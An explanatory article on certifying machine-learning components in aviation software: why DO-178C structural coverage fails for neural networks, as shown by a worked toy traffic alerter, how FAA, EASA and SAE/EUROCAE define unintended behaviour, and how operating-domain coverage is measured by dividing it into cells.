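# Finding and handling unintended behaviour in machine-learning components of safety-critical aviation software

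## How airborne software is verified, and why a neural network does not fit

Aviation software is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or destroy an aircraft. Examples include the software that runs flight controls and the software that warns pilots of other traffic. Before such software can be used on a commercial aircraft, its developer has to convince a certification authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that it meets its requirements and does nothing else that could endanger the flight.

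The industry has a settled way of showing both for hand-written programs, but it does not fit machine learning well. A machine-learning program gets its behaviour from example data rather than a programmer's instructions, and engineers want it on aircraft mainly for work that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as recognising an object in a camera image. Sometimes they want it for efficiency. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA overview by Goodloe, mentions fuel management systems that might need far less computing than conventional ones. In either case, someone has to account for the component's unintended behaviour, which here means any output that violates a requirement or that no requirement calls for. The component is called an ML constituent, a single unit made up of the trained model or models and the data processing they need.

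### Assurance levels and requirements-based tests

The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C. It appeared in December 2011 and regulators recognised it in 2013 (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*); its predecessor, DO-178B, had been the primary route to approval for about two decades. The number of DO-178C objectives that apply to a piece of software depends on its design assurance level (DAL). A safety assessment of the whole system sets the level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

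The required level depends on how the software is used. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, considers three uses of a neural network that finds and classifies airport signs in camera images. Level D is enough if the network only triggers a voice that reads the signs to a pilot who can also see them. The paper arrives at level C if the network can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign and the pilot can override it. If the aircraft taxis itself using those signs, the network needs level B or A.

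Whatever the level, verification starts from written requirements. One sample requirement for the sign reader is that it recognise a sign less than 75 metres away (the figure is arbitrary). Engineers refine such high-level requirements into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Testers then derive tests from the requirements. Each test has an input and an expected result, which the tester works out from the requirement, never from the program. The tests must include both normal and abnormal inputs. For levels A to D they must cover every high-level requirement, and for levels A to C every low-level requirement too.

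A program can pass all of these tests and still contain behaviour nobody asked for, because programmers almost always create logic that a reader could not have predicted from the requirements. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) make this point in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide from NASA, the FAA and industry to the rules under DO-178B. One of their examples is a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer sets "red is on" whenever the red lamp is lit, and another sets it whenever neither green nor yellow is lit. The two versions give the same result when exactly one lamp is lit, but when all three are off, only the second sets "red is on". A tester working from the requirement alone does not know which version the programmer wrote.

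### What structural coverage is for

The industry addresses this gap with structural coverage. While the requirements-based tests run, a tool records which parts of the program's structure they exercise. If the tests show that every intended function works, and the record shows that they exercised all the code, an unintended function is less likely to go undetected. According to the official rationale, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, this combination gives only "a greater level of confidence", and tests from requirements cannot supply the evidence alone. Structural coverage still has the same purpose in the guidance that accompanies DO-178C, as the extract in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) confirms.

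Coverage gaps are useful because an engineer has to find the cause of each one. If no test reached line 212, for example, the testers may have forgotten a case, the line may do something necessary that nobody wrote down as a requirement, or the line may not belong in the program. The engineer must write any new test from a requirement rather than from line 212 itself, because a test written from the code tends to take the code's own output as the right answer.

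DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage, each stricter than the last. A decision with two conditions is enough to compare them, such as sounding the alert if traffic is near (A) or the pilot has pressed the test button (B). TF stands for a test in which A is true and B is false.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Levels | Tests that suffice for "A or B" | A wrong decision that still passes |
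|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Execute every statement | A, B, C | TF | Always alert |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B | TF, FF | "A" alone: the button does nothing |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition changes the outcome by itself | A | TF, FT, FF | "A or B, but not both" |

MC/DC works by comparing pairs of tests. Between TF and FF, only A changes and the alert goes from on to off, so A affects the alert. Between FT and FF, only B changes and the alert changes again, so the button affects it too. A program that ignored the button would fail on FT. By the same reasoning, the tests for an "and" would be TT, FT and TF. Even MC/DC misses some errors, as the last column shows, because it does not require testing TT on an "or".

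MC/DC is attractive because it needs far fewer tests than trying every combination of conditions. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ if the conditions are independent. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. Trying every combination would take roughly 69 billion, or about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Decisions this large occur in real avionics. The tutorial cites a count of the logic in five level A avionics units from 1995, in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions.

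MC/DC checks logic but barely checks numbers. For example, if the software must act when a value is at most 5,000, testing it with −30,000 and 30,000 makes the decision both true and false. That satisfies MC/DC, but the code would pass both tests even if the programmer had typed 500 by mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend tests just below, at and just above the threshold, which they note is more than MC/DC requires. A conventional program has few such constants, and a reviewer can look up each one in the requirements.

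### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists almost entirely of such constants. It computes with neurons, simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the products and another constant, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron is "on" when it returns a positive number and "off" when it returns 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

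A neural network's weights are set by training, not written by hand. Training starts from some initial values and runs labelled examples through the network. A loss function measures how far each output is from the desired one, and an optimisation algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the engineers stop training and freeze the weights. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from a joint project of aircraft makers, suppliers, the FAA and NASA, concluded that the first machine learning in commercial aviation would be frozen in this way and would not continue learning in service.

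For a concrete case, take an invented traffic alerter with two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The input x1 is the distance to another aircraft and x2 is the speed at which the two are closing. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 3·h2 − 0.2

It alerts when y is above 0. The neuron h1 is easy to interpret, since it grows as the other aircraft gets nearer and faster. The purpose of h2 is harder to guess. It activates when distance and speed add up to more than 1, and it lowers the score with three times the weight that h1 has in raising it. Suppose training simply produced h2.

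The alerter has two requirements. R1 requires an alert whenever x1 is at most 0.3 and x2 is at least 0.6 (close and closing fast). R2 requires silence whenever x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.5 (far off and closing slowly). Together they specify the output for 37% of the square of possible inputs and leave the rest unspecified.

Test A comes from R1. It sets x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.8, and the expected result is an alert. The arithmetic gives h1 = 0.7, h2 = 0 and y = 0.5, so the network alerts and the test passes.

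### Full coverage from a single test

A programmer who implements this network will not write separate code for h1 and h2. The usual form is a loop that handles every neuron in the layer with the same few lines and looks up the weights in a table:

```
for each hidden neuron j:
    s = bias[j]
    for each input i:
        s = s + weight[j][i] * x[i]
    if s > 0:
        h[j] = s
    else:
        h[j] = 0
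```

Now run test A through it. On the first pass, for h1, the sum is 0.7, so the program takes the upper branch. On the second pass, for h2, the sum is 0.1 + 0.8 − 1 = −0.1, and the program takes the lower branch. One test has executed every statement in the loop and taken its only "if" both ways. Because that "if" contains a single condition, there is nothing further for MC/DC to demand. The loop has full structural coverage to the standard of level A. (Had the programmer written the ReLU as max(0, s), the loop would not even have a branch of its own.)

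The comparison of y with 0 is outside the loop, and covering it requires one test that produces no alert. A test of R2 does this with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2, which give y = −0.2 and no alert, as R2 requires. With one passing test for each of the two requirements, the coverage report shows 100% for the whole alerter.

The alerter is still faulty. If another aircraft is at x1 = 0.3 and closing at the top of the range, x2 = 1, then h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.3, so y = 0.7 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.4. The network gives no alert, although R1 requires one. In both earlier tests h2 was 0, so its weight of −3 had no effect. Changing that weight to +3 or −300 would leave the outputs and coverage of both tests unchanged.

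A careful tester who tried the corners of R1 would have found this fault straight away, and with two inputs, trying the corners is good advice. But the coverage report, whose one purpose is to show where more tests are needed, gives no reason to test there. The advice is also hard to apply to the sign-reading network, whose input is an image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers, and whose requirements refer to lighting and visibility rather than ranges of pixel values.

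If the same alerter were written by hand, the work of h2 would be a separate statement: if x1 + x2 is more than 1, subtract three times the excess from the score. Neither test would have executed the subtraction, so the tool would have flagged it. Somebody would then have asked which requirement it served, and the review would probably have exposed the fault. The network's program instead computes h1 and h2 in a loop, using the same lines of code for both, and those lines count as covered once they have run for any neuron.

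Experiments on real networks support this. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a paper on testing deep networks, found that a single randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage for most of the systems tested. In a fuller comparison, ten random inputs reached 100% in each of fifteen networks, for tasks from reading handwritten digits to steering a car and detecting malware. Pei and colleagues counted lines of Python, which corresponds roughly to statement coverage, the weakest of the three measures. They did not measure MC/DC, and none of the code was avionics. By themselves, the experiments settle the matter only for statement coverage, though later citations sometimes suggest a broader result. The stricter measures are unlikely to do better, because any layer in the loop with some neurons on and others off takes the ReLU branch both ways on a single input.

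*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines the DO-178C objectives as they apply to a neural network, and concludes that the structural coverage objectives are achievable but generally not representative. A developer can meet them honestly and still learn almost nothing about unintended function. One response is to measure coverage of neurons instead of lines of code. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposes such criteria, modelled on MC/DC.

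### Where the behaviour is

The traditional defence against unwanted code has two parts, coverage and traceability, which is the practice of linking each piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. The link can be just the requirement's number in a comment above a function, as in an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). Its value comes from trying to write it, because an engineer who cannot find a requirement for a function may discover that the function is unnecessary or introduces something unwanted. A requirement with no code linked to it is often one that somebody forgot to implement.

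The alerter's loop can be traced to both requirements, but it is specific to neither. It would be identical in a network that read runway signs, because training changes only the values in memory that the code uses, not the code itself. This alerter differs from other networks of its shape only in its nine numbers (six weights and three biases). One can try to trace those instead, but no single number implements R1. The −3, for example, contributes to the silence that breaks R1, but it also lowers the score across a large part of the square where there is no requirement. A patient engineer can still work out the consequences of nine numbers by hand, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map weights to functions when there are millions.

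DO-178C has a category called parameter data items for data that controls a program's behaviour from outside the code, typically configuration tables. If a network's weights were placed in this category, the developer would have to verify all program behaviour that results from them. This is practical for a short table, but for a large network it leaves the original verification problem unsolved, and Dmitriev and colleagues rule it out. They propose instead to treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements from which the programmer writes the code. This works for level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply. At levels A to C those objectives do apply, and testers would have to show that they had covered every requirement expressed in the weights.

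Aravantinos and Diehl doubt that low-level requirements for such a function can exist. If engineers could break "recognise a pedestrian" into steps precise enough to code from, they could write the program themselves and would not need a network. They suggest replacing low-level requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, since the software needs these to produce the weights. Goodloe similarly writes that in machine learning "the data is the algorithm".

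In conventional software, an engineer can trace an unintended behaviour to something specific, such as particular lines of code, as Cofer observes in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*. In a neural network, the behaviour may instead emerge from the training data, in which case it can't be removed by deleting a line of code. An input unlike anything in that data can activate a combination of neurons that was never active in training and lead to a dangerous output.

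How serious this problem is depends on the task. Goodloe separates functions by whether engineers can write what he calls an actionable specification, one precise enough to check an output against. Collision avoidance has one, because people already know how to build such systems by conventional means, and R1 and R2 give the alerter one for at least part of its inputs. A tester can therefore say that silence at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1 is wrong, even though no coverage tool will flag it. For a network that has to recognise things in images, the only specification may be a large collection of examples. If an image resembles none of them, the tester has no written statement of which answer is intended.

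## What counts as unintended behaviour, and what the authorities ask for

Anyone searching a trained network for unintended behaviour first has to define the term. Its meaning is fairly settled in conventional avionics, but engineers and regulators use it in at least three ways in machine learning. A developer who adopts one definition may never test an input that would be important under another.

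### Three meanings of one term

In DO-178C practice, a function is unintended if no requirement accounts for it. The alerter's silence at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1 violates R1 and is also a symptom of the neuron h2, which no requirement accounts for. Traceability cannot single out h2, though, because h1 does not trace to any single requirement either.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the same problem for learned implementations in general, where the links from one level of requirements to the next "are broken".

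The FAA has also used "unintended behaviour" in a quite different sense, to mean a model's output for inputs outside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions and inputs for which developers build the component. In this usage, any output for inputs inside the ODD is intended behaviour. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports the usage from the FAA's technical exchange meetings with industry.

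Suppose the alerter's ODD is the whole square, covering every distance and closing speed from 0 to 1. The input x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1 is on the edge of the square, which is part of the ODD. In the FAA's usage, the missing alert is therefore intended behaviour that is wrong, so it counts as an error.

The FAA expects the modelling data, the examples from which engineers build the model, to cover all valid inputs. The stated purpose of this coverage is to define the intended behaviour. If the data cover the operational design domain (ODD), engineers have a reference for the model's output anywhere inside it and can measure any disagreement as an error. They have no such reference outside the ODD.

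A third, looser meaning comes from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart. Their joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), examines whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with how engineers develop machine learning. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, data-driven development makes unexpected behaviours harder to predict and detect by conventional methods, and gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviours. "Unintended" here is close to "unexpected". The alerter's fault qualifies if nobody expected it, and engineers would first check the training data, which may have included few fast-closing aircraft at x1 = 0.3. The weakness of this meaning is that reviewers with different expectations would classify different behaviours as unintended.

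EASA's first guidelines listed the lack of any guarantee that a model is free of "unintended function" among the challenges of machine learning. In its requirements, EASA mostly addresses this problem indirectly, by naming properties that a sound ML constituent must have.

### How the meaning changes the search

Three inputs to the alerter show how far the first two meanings differ. The second is a close aircraft approaching at moderate speed, which neither R1 nor R2 covers. The third is a close aircraft approaching 40% faster than the top of the scale.

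| Input | What the alerter does | DO-178C practice | FAA usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0.3, x2 = 1.0 | y = −0.4: silent, against R1 | Failed requirement, caused by logic that no requirement accounts for | Intended behaviour, with an error |
| x1 = 0.1, x2 = 0.4 | y = 0.1: alerts, with no requirement either way | Function without a requirement | Intended behaviour; the modelling data decide whether it is an error |
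| x1 = 0.1, x2 = 1.4 | y = −0.4: silent, beyond the range that R1 assumes | Depends on what the requirements say about abnormal inputs | Unintended behaviour |

An engineer told to look for unintended behaviour in the FAA's sense would work outside the square, establishing how the system recognises an input that does not belong and what the network does with one that gets through. The engineer would find the third input but miss the first, even though both have the same cause, h2 outweighing h1, and produce the same score. If one team handles behaviour outside the ODD and another handles error inside it, each could report its half as a separate problem.

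The second input is the easiest to overlook. The alert may be sensible or it may be a nuisance to the pilot, and only someone who knows the system's purpose can say which. DO-178C practice makes developers ask such a person, because no requirement calls for the alert, but the FAA's usage does not if the modelling data happen to contain alerts at that input.

Under the FAA's usage, the fault is still subject to requirements, because error inside the ODD has to meet them. But engineers usually report error as a rate over many inputs, while they usually investigate an unintended function as a single case, however rare. The silent patch takes up 1% of the square, or a twelfth of the region that R1 covers. That might be acceptable as an error rate, but an alerter that stays silent while another aircraft approaches at top speed would almost certainly be rejected.

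### EASA: assurance of the learning

EASA's central concept is learning assurance. In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency argued that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process. It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on sampled data performs adequately on unseen operational data.

The later definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, covers all the planned and systematic work by which a developer shows that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the ML constituent satisfies its requirements "at a specified level of performance", and that it generalises and withstands disturbance well enough.

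The phrase about performance matters for the alerter because whether the fault counts as a violation can depend on the alert rate its developer chose before testing. Suppose the developer requires the network to alert in at least 90% of the situations that R1 covers. If those situations are spread evenly over R1's region, the network alerts in almost 92% of them and passes despite the fault. It would fail if the developer required 95%.

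EASA sets out its expectations in a series of concept papers, which break learning assurance into numbered objectives. Several of them bear directly on unintended behaviour:

- **Performance (LM-02 and LM-05).** The applicant chooses performance metrics and checks the model against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions.
- **Generalisation (LM-04).** The applicant provides quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises. A bound might state, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in service will exceed the rate in testing by no more than two percentage points.
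- **Data quality (DM-07 and DM-08).** The applicant defines what makes the data good enough, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and then verifies the data against that definition.
- **Transfer to the aircraft (LM-06).** The applicant documents every change between the training environment and the airborne one, and shows that none of them degrades the model's behaviour.

EASA also expects the model to be robust. Small perturbations or noise in the input should not disrupt the output, a property often called stability. The model must also handle adverse and off-nominal situations.

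Of these, the generalisation bound is the hardest to supply. EASA anticipates a mix of extensive testing on varied data and theoretical analysis, and it ran a research project called MLEAP partly to find out how an applicant could produce such a bound in practice. Even a good bound limits only how often the model is wrong on average. For the alerter, that average is the same whether the errors are scattered harmlessly or all lie in one part of the input space where an aircraft is approaching fast. The requirements on data and robustness have to make up for that.

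The work follows a W-shaped process. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* shows this as an overlay on the V-shaped cycle of conventional development, in which each design step on the way down has a matching verification step on the way up. The extra V covers data management and the training and verification of the model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the ODD crucial to the developer's argument in this process because it fixes the conditions under which the constituent must operate as expected and guides the selection and preparation of data. A poorly defined ODD would therefore weaken both the data and the tests.

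For now, EASA will accept only ML constituents that contain no items at level A or B and that developers train offline (before the system enters service) by supervised learning (on labelled examples). It makes no allowance for a network being only a small part of a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues considered three uses of the sign-reading network. Reading signs aloud (level D) and braking automatically (level C) fall within these limits, but having the aircraft taxi itself by the signs does not.

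None of this is regulation yet. EASA currently handles applications project by project, through special conditions and certification review items based on the concept papers. Its first step towards general rules was NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the section on high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the notice's subjects, and reports that EASA wants room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

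Ten months later, EASA had not turned the proposal into a rule. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had reported a three-month consultation and a second notice, planned for 2026, that would add the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain. The comment period closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second notice.

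In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to harder cases: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. Developers of simple supervised networks have ample guidance but do not yet have a final rule to follow.

EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, offered questions for authorities that must judge an application now. Some would be awkward for the alerter's developer to answer, including what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how anyone will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after the system enters service.

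### The FAA: one project at a time

The FAA starts from its existing regulations, which require a designer to show that a system performs its intended function and to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. In its roadmap, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for what it calls learned AI, a model that does not change in operation. Learning AI, which continues to adapt in service, remains a research topic. If a developer retrains a learned model on data from service, the new version has to go through safety assurance again.

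In the roadmap, the FAA is less confident about the methods underlying the rules. Besides the loss of traceability, it sees a problem with failure analysis. Engineers normally list the ways an item can fail and work out the effect of each, but the anomalous behaviour of a learned model may not be "identified, or even identifiable". The FAA's concern applies inside the ODD as much as outside it, so it is broader than the definition from the technical exchange meetings. The roadmap suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by further tests of the whole system and the aircraft.

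The FAA doubts that a single guideline could specify the right evidence for every application, so it uses issue papers, in which the agency and an applicant agree on how a particular project will show compliance. It has already agreed on one for a level D advisory tool from Collins Aerospace. The roadmap recommends gaining experience this way on low-risk functions, experimental aircraft and small drones before moving to more critical applications.

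Bezzecchi and colleagues list six engineering characteristics of a trained model from the technical exchange meetings. The list is the clearest statement of what the FAA expects applicants to show. The last column applies each characteristic to the alerter.

| Characteristic | Meaning | What it would show about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | The fault, if the data include an example from that corner |
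| Behaviour | The model's output, intended inside the ODD and unintended outside it | Nothing: the silence counts as intended |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model is in use | An error rate of about 1%, for inputs spread evenly over the square |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is | How far to rely on the output overall, but not where it fails |
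| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A score that falls as closing speed rises |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid inputs | A gap, if the data contain no examples from that corner |

Sensitivity is the most revealing here. While h1 is on and h2 is off, raising x2 by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1. Once both neurons are on, the same change lowers the score by 0.2, because h1 adds 0.1 and h2 subtracts 0.3. An engineer could see without referring to R1 that an alerter is suspect if its score drops as traffic approaches faster.

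Expected error is a much poorer guide, because close aircraft at the top of the speed range are probably rare in real traffic. That would push the measured error rate well below 1% and make the alerter look better than it is.

The FAA expects each applicant to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The wording of these requirements matters a great deal. A limit on the average size of the change in score would probably miss the fault. A requirement that the score never fall as closing speed rises would catch it, but the applicant has to think of that requirement first. For a network that processes images, there may be no such simple relation to specify.

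### The joint standard and its delay

Both authorities accept DO-178C, so a developer can follow the same software standard on either side of the Atlantic. A committee that SAE and EUROCAE set up in 2019 is trying to write an equivalent for machine learning, numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE.

The standard adds a layer for the ML constituent between a system's requirements and the software or hardware that implements the system. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes the constituent as the point where developers switch from conventional system development to a process specific to machine learning. They write requirements for the constituent, manage the data, design and train the model, and verify the result. Before the code goes through DO-178C as usual, they must also make sure that the planned implementation will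 preserve the trained model's performance, which they cannot check one software item at a time.

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, at level C or below, for aircraft with or without crew and for air traffic management. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, a developer may not use the standard. It also excludes information security and human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not yet agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B, where a single undiscovered behaviour could do the most harm.

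The standard has not been published. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, planned a second ballot for March 2026 and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, for the European half of the committee, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document of worked use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, which is also the target for a report on reinforcement learning.

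The delay affects EASA in particular. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main concern about the standard was whether it would be ready in time to support the agency's rulemaking under the AI Act.

### Process or finished model

The FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft emphasises the development process and not evaluation of the model that flies. The alerter shows why this might matter. A team could curate its data, document its training runs, test on an independent sample and meet a 90% requirement, and still deliver a network in which h2 silences the alert. The records would be in order, and only an examination of the finished network would reveal the problem.

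The committee's presentation at the FAA's August 2025 meeting comes closest to a reply, although it is not labelled as one. SAE International and EUROCAE argue that system-level requirements on performance and data quality guide the whole process, so developers do not follow it for its own sake. They add that a deployed model is ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The cap at level C and the ban on learning in service limit the harm from anything that developers miss. They also describe their approach as performance-based, because they consider safety in machine learning synonymous with performance at thresholds.

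The cap is the most convincing of these points, though it reduces the consequences of a hidden fault and not the chance of one. The remark about correct and incorrect software assumes that we can tell them apart, but how to do so is the question at issue. It is also hard to equate safety with meeting performance thresholds, because the alerter can meet a respectable threshold and still fail where failure is most dangerous.

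There is still a good case for process, and DO-178C relies heavily on it. No one can test an image network on every input, and engineers can use a careful record of the data to find where the model had few examples to learn from and test it more thoroughly there. The two positions also overlap in practice. The draft standard includes verification of the trained model against its requirements, and one of the FAA's six characteristics, data completeness, concerns the development data more than the finished product. The disagreement is mostly about which kind of evidence should count most in the decision. Under either approach, the applicant has to decide which inputs the data and tests must cover, which is difficult for anything larger than the alerter.

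## Covering the operating domain with data and tests

The alerter's ODD fits on one line, but a real component's ODD is more like a long table. If nobody lists a condition in that table, it is likely to be missing from both the data and the tests.

### Writing the domain down

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* contains tables of operating conditions for two collision avoidance networks, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. Each row names a condition and marks it as included or excluded. Other columns give its range and unit, the sensor that measures it and the expected distribution of its values. In the vertical network's table, for example, an intruder (the other aircraft) may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute.

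The horizontal network's table has 16 conditions. The MLEAP project's ODD for a comparable system had six. It omitted how fast the aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice, and the type of intruder, so a developer could fill the data with helicopters or include none and still comply with the ODD.

A longer table of operating conditions can still be wrong. The table for the vertical network, for example, sets both pilot reaction time and GPS error to zero. Simulated encounters in which every pilot responds instantly would fully cover the reaction-time row, even though real pilots take time to respond. Comparing the data with the table cannot reveal such a mistake, so EASA expects subject-matter experts to review the operational design domain (ODD) itself.

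Ranges also leave out how the parameters depend on each other. An altitude gap of 1,500 feet matters if two aircraft are a minute from their closest approach, but not if they are five seconds from it, because they have no time to close the gap. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dependencies that engineers can derive from physics, like this one, from statistical dependencies that they have to estimate from data. A table of separate ranges can't express either kind, so it allows every combination of values, including impossible ones.

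### Dividing the domain into cells

Once the ODD exists, the developer has to show that the test data cover all of it. EASA calls this property completeness but does not specify how to demonstrate it. A common approach is to divide each parameter's range into intervals and check which combinations of intervals (cells) contain a test.

For the alerter, intervals of 0.1 divide R1's region into twelve cells. A test at the centre of each gives these scores, all of which should be above 0:

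| | x1 = 0.05 | x1 = 0.15 | x1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 = 0.95** | 0.7 | 0.3 | **−0.1** |
| **x2 = 0.85** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **x2 = 0.75** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **x2 = 0.65** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The test at (0.25, 0.95) exposes the fault. At that point h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.2, so y = 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the alerter gives no alert. The tester did not need to suspect h2 or have access to the weights.

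The result depends on cell size. If the tester cuts the same region into only two cells, at x2 = 0.8, the centres are (0.15, 0.7) and (0.15, 0.9). They score 0.35 and 0.4, so both tests pass, and coverage is again 100%.

Measured coverage also depends on whether the tester counts combinations of parameters or single parameters. Tests at (0.05, 0.95), (0.15, 0.85), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.05, 0.65) cover every interval of x1 and every interval of x2, and all four pass. A report of coverage for each parameter separately would show no gaps, although eight of the twelve cells are empty.

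Even a test in the right cell can miss the fault. Suppose the tester uses recorded data instead of cell centres, and the only record in the top right cell is (0.21, 0.91). At that point the neuron h2 is on and cuts the score from 0.5 to 0.14, which still produces an alert. Stefani and colleagues relate this problem to Voas's model of software testing, in which a test finds a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a cell guarantees only the first condition. The cell below, centred on (0.25, 0.85), passes its test even though the alerter is silent in a quarter of it.

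### How the number of cells grows

Dividing each of the alerter's two parameters into ten intervals splits its square domain into 100 cells. At the same resolution, five parameters would give 100,000 cells and ten parameters would give ten billion.

Covering every pair of intervals takes fewer tests than covering every full combination. Any two of the five parameters have 100 combinations of intervals, so a pairwise test set needs at least 100 tests, each covering ten pairs. The alerter's fault depends on only two inputs, so a pairwise set would include a test in its cell, but it could easily miss a fault that appears only when an aircraft is close, closing fast and climbing.

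The other way to save effort is to discard cells that do not matter. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that gives pilots vertical advice. They divided altitude into 30-foot intervals, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and time into one-second intervals.

| Parameter | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals after simplification |
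|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine values | 9 | 1 |
| **All combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

The team then removed cells in which the vertical gap was too large for a conflict. An encounter counts as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically, and the pilot's own aircraft can close at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With *t* seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the gap is at most 100 + 53*t* feet. This limit is about 630 feet at ten seconds, and beyond 26 seconds it excludes no part of the altitude range. The team also removed encounters in which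 the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells.

They checked these cells against 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. Before the physical cuts, the same data had covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or roughly 300 rows per covered cell. The team expected low coverage because those simulations were not designed to fill the ODD. The list of empty cells is useful because engineers can turn it into new scenarios, run them, and check again until no cells are empty.

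The paper reports a reduction of about 60% that preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but this figure covers only the step from 192,000 to 76,416 cells. The earlier simplification removed 99.7% of the cells, including every encounter with a climbing or descending intruder. It also merged the nine values of the previous advice, although the system uses that input to keep its advice consistent. Full coverage of the remaining cells would be evidence only about intruders in level flight.

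The physical cuts make sense for finding missed conflicts, but they are less suited to finding unintended behaviour. If two aircraft are moving apart and the network advises one pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft, that output is dangerous, but the method has discarded the cell it falls in. The same reasoning applied to the alerter would discard much of R2's region, because R2 is about traffic that poses little threat, and nobody would then check whether the alerter stays silent there.

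The reduction saves little time in running the network, because an ordinary computer can run a small network on 55 million inputs in minutes. Simulating whole encounters and deciding whether each piece of advice was right take much more work. A developer could do these only for the reduced set and still run the network on the full set to look for simple violations, such as advice to climb towards an intruder just above.

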